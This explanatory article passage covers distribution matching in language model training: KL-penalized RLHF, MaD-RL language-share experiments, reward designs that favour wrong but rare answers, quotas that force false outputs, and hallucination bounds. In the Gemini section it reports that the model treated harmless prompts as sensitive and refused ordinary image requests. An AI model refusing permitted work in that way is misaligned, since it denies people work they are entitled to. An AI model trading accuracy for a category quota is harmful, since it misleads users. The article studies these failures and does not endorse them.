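where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues prove that the best policy under this combined reward is

$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. So reward maximization with this penalty has a target distribution of its own, although the developer never chose it directly. In his thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, accordingly describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching.

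The implied target is a poor way to set a quota. Suppose each biography of a woman earns a reward of 1 and every other biography earns 0. With β = 1.18, the reward multiplies the odds of writing about a woman by 7/3, which raises the share from 30% to 50%. But if the model writes about women 10% of the time when asked for biographies of engineers, the same reward raises that share to only 21%.

The penalty also makes the policy slightly less honest. Because it depends on the policy's own probabilities, it turns an otherwise per-item score into an aggregate one. Suppose the earlier model, which considers A right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, originally gives the two answers in those proportions. If the trainer rewards correctness with β = 0.1, the best policy answers A 92% of the time rather than 100%. It answers B the other 8% of the time, despite considering B less likely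 to be right, because the penalty discourages moving away from the original model. A smaller β reduces this share.

### How closely MaD-RL met its targets

MaD-RL, Meta's method of rewarding categories that fall short of a target, lets a developer set each category's share directly. Kulkarni and colleagues tested rewards based on the four distance measures compared earlier, using Qwen3-4B and two targets for five categories. The uniform target gives each category 20%, while the peaked target gives three categories a third each and the other two nothing.

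In the mathematics tests, the categories were the languages of the solutions: English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French. In the programming test, they were Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript. The original model almost always used English or Python. Since training can't reward a category that never appears, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions in all five languages. They then trained it with 16 responses per problem and tested it on new problems whose prompts didn't mention a language. For comparison, they trained the same starting model for correctness alone, and in the programming test that model mostly went back to Python.

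The measure of remaining distance from the target was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With the uniform target, the median divergence was below 0.005 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and below 0.008 on the harder MATH set. Those values correspond to typical errors of about 4 and 5 percentage points in each language's share.

The peaked target was harder to match because it excluded the languages the model knew best: English and Chinese in mathematics, and Python and C++ in programming. The table shows the median divergence for two of the four rewards. The figure in brackets is the share of responses in excluded languages that would produce this divergence if the other three languages were equally common.

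| Task | Squared distance | Kullback–Leibler, policy first |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0218 (6%) | 0.0064 (2%) |
| MATH | 0.0291 (8%) | 0.0065 (2%) |
| Programming | 0.0949 (25%) | 0.0059 (2%) |

Matching a target lowered accuracy compared with training for correctness alone. The ranges below cover both targets and all four rewards.

| Task | Correctness only | With a target distribution |
|---|---|---|
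| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2% to 84.0% |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1% to 45.4% |
| Programming | 37.9% | 31.7% to 35.2% |

The loss was between 1.2 and 8.5 points, mostly because the models with a target improved less rather than got worse. They finished between 0.2 points below and 10.4 points above the fine-tuned model they started from.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if a target requires languages the model uses less well. Before this training, the model got 46.5% of its C++ programs right and 15.1% of its Go programs. Afterwards, depending on the target and the reward, Go accuracy had risen to 16.5–21.0% and C++ accuracy had fallen to 35.2–43.8%. These figures don't show how much the model's skill in each language changed, because the model also chooses which language to use for each problem. It might, for example, use Go mainly for easy problems.

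No distance measure was best in every experiment. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the policy first gave the closest match to the target in five of the six combinations of task and target. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained for the distribution alone, without a reward for correctness, the version with the target first was best. They did not establish why.

### Rewarding wrong answers for adding variety

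A trainer who wants both correct answers and a target mix of outputs has to combine two rewards, and Kulkarni and colleagues tried two ways to do this. The *additive* form is a weighted average of correctness (1 or 0) and the distributional reward d, with 55% to 90% of the weight on correctness. The *gated* form multiplies correctness by 1 + λd, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment, so a wrong response gets zero reward regardless of its category.

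The additive form can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. Suppose a group contains 15 right solutions in English and one wrong solution in Hindi, and the target is 20% for each of the five languages. Under the Kullback–Leibler reward with the target as the first argument, d is the target share divided by the actual share, minus 1, which is −0.79 for English and +2.2 for Hindi.

| Combined reward | Right solution in English | Wrong solution in Hindi |
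|---|---|---|
| Additive, 90% on correctness | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Additive, 55% on correctness | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Gated, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0 |

With 55% of the weight on correctness, training favors the wrong solution because its language is rare. The squared distance can't cause this reversal in groups of 16 at any weight tested, because its rewards for different categories are too close together. This also helps explain why the squared distance often fit the targets worst.

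The gated form is safe only while 1 + λd stays positive. If d is the Kullback–Leibler reward with the policy first, it can fall far below −1 for an excluded category. Suppose half the solutions in a group are in English, and the trainer has set the target for English to 0.1% instead of zero to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Then d is about −6.2 for English, and with λ = 1 a right English solution gets a reward of −5.2, less than any wrong solution. To prevent this, a trainer can choose a smaller λ or set a minimum for the multiplier.

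In the experiments, neither form consistently came closer to the target. The additive form better fit all three peaked targets and the uniform programming target. The gated form had slightly lower divergences on the two uniform mathematics targets, but those differences were too small to distinguish from sampling error.

### When a quota requires false answers

Whether a model can match a target distribution and stay honest depends on how many of the target's categories are true. Kulkarni and colleagues trained for the distribution alone on prompts where every option is true, such as the one about the five oceans. Their peaked target excluded the first two options in alphabetical order (the Arctic and the Atlantic for the ocean prompt), but every remaining answer was still true.

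But the model has to know all the true options. On new topics, at most 4% of answers fell outside the list of true options when the prompt included it, compared with 10% to 24% when it didn't, depending on the reward and the target. The rewards that matched the targets most closely also tended to produce the most invalid answers. This is probably because they favor rare answers more strongly, and a model that can't produce a fifth true option may give a false one.

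If a question has only one true answer, a target distribution that includes other answers requires some outputs to be wrong, as in the earlier example of Canberra and Sydney.

For some requests, accuracy depends on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a committee has eight men and two women. If a user asks for the name of any member, a model can name women half the time without misleading anybody. If the user asks for a member chosen at random, the model should name women 20% of the time, and naming them half the time misrepresents the draw even though every name is real. The same applies to the coin and the simulated town. A simulated resident who opposes the bridge is a character and doesn't express the model's own opinion, but a model that splits residents 50/50 misrepresents a town where 60% favor the bridge.

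A developer may want balance over all requests instead of within each one. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a variant that counts categories over a batch of prompts. A policy could match the target distribution by varying its answers only where a prompt leaves the choice open. But the distributional reward for a category is the same on every prompt in the batch, so the policy has just as much incentive to vary its answers where only one category is accurate. Keeping those answers accurate requires something else, such as a reward for correctness.

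### Gemini's historical images

Google faced this problem in February 2024, three weeks after it added images of people to its Gemini app. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes public anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google paused the feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the mistake in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the refusals had a different cause. Over time, the model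 had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

Only a set of images can show a range of people, but Gemini had to apply that goal to one image at a time. A dog walker can have any ethnicity, so varying it makes no picture inaccurate. But varying the ethnicity of a German soldier in 1943 can make the picture historically inaccurate, and a user who sees only that picture doesn't see the larger set of images that the variation was meant to balance.

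Raghavan does not describe how Google did the tuning, so the case isn't evidence about distributional rewards in particular, but it does show that the right target depends on the prompt. MaD-RL's formulas allow a separate target for each prompt, but Kulkarni and colleagues used the same target for every prompt in a run. Setting separate targets requires someone to first judge which individual outputs are acceptable for each prompt.

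### Pretraining as distribution matching

The largest example of distribution matching is *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Huang and colleagues write the connection as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})=\text{cross-entropy loss}-\text{entropy of the data}.$$

The entropy of the data is fixed, so lowering the loss brings the model's distribution closer to that of the training text.

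The loss is the logarithmic score, so it rewards honest predictions, but problems start when someone uses those predictions to generate text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor should treat them as plausible. But if a model makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

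### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala prove that this problem has a minimum size, even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument starts with the *missing mass*, the probability that the next document will contain a fact that the training text lacks. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the *Good–Turing estimate*, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, approximates it closely. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by the number of documents.

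This works because a document hidden at random can stand in for a new one. Its fact is missing from the other documents exactly when that fact appears only once in the data. The share of documents with such a fact therefore estimates how often a new document will contain a new fact.

Suppose a training set consists of a million posts about lunches, and 300,000 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The estimate is then that about 30% of future posts will describe lunches that aren't in the training set. A model whose distribution matches the source of the posts should also write about such lunches 30% of the time. But the training set doesn't show which unseen lunches really happened, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of the model's posts about unseen lunches will be false.

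The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of falsehoods a model generates is at least

$$\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of documents. If there are 100,000 plausible false lunches for every true one, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must then make false statements at least 29% of the time.

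Here, a model is calibrated if, whenever it generates many statements with the same probability, that probability equals their average frequency in real text. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. The model can therefore be calibrated while spreading 30% of its output evenly over all unseen lunches, even though nearly all of them are false.

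Kalai and Vempala use a model of this kind to show that the bound can't be much higher. The model repeats facts from the training set 70% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 30%. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 30% of its statements are false. A model that only repeats its training data makes no false statements, but its miscalibration is about 30 points, which reduces the bound to zero.

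### What the theorem assumes

The proof simplifies by assuming that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This last assumption limits the result to *arbitrary* facts, which no rule predicts. The result does not cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules and work out sums it has never seen.

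The theorem therefore predicts different error rates for different subjects. Kalai and Vempala suggest that references to books and articles usually appear several times in the training data, so statistical necessity doesn't explain why models invent them. Limited memory is another possible cause.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects the share of false statements a model produces. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often each statement was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay well below the share of facts seen once.

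Miao and Kearns then deliberately made language models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. They fine-tuned T5-Small on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have continued to improve it slowly. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often.

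Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under the same main assumptions, a model that generates statements absent from its training data will very probably generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't prevent this if the model still generates new statements. In their setting, a model can reliably avoid falsehoods only by keeping to statements in its training data.

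### Abstention and later training

The "must" in the theorem's title applies to a model that matches its training text. Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, because later training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated. They point to GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse after reinforcement learning, although that test measured a different kind of calibration from the theorem's.

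Kalai and colleagues respond to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that a model can also decline to answer. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is asked about an unfamiliar birthday makes no false statements, but its output no longer resembles the text it learned from, in which people usually give the date.

A model can still write false statements when its training text contains many honest admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to prompts and to training data that includes abstentions by comparing writing with checking. Any language model can serve as a checker if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Their proof considers the checker's error rate on a set of statements, half valid and half false. A calibrated model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the checker's,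 apart from small corrections. So a calibrated model that can't tell the right birthday from wrong ones will also write wrong birthdays.

The solution is to stop using the distribution of human text as the target for these questions. A model can still express calibrated confidence in the ordinary sense, for example by honestly saying that it doesn't know a person's birthday and that each date has about a 1 in 365 chance. A model that matches human text instead names one of those dates as if it knew.
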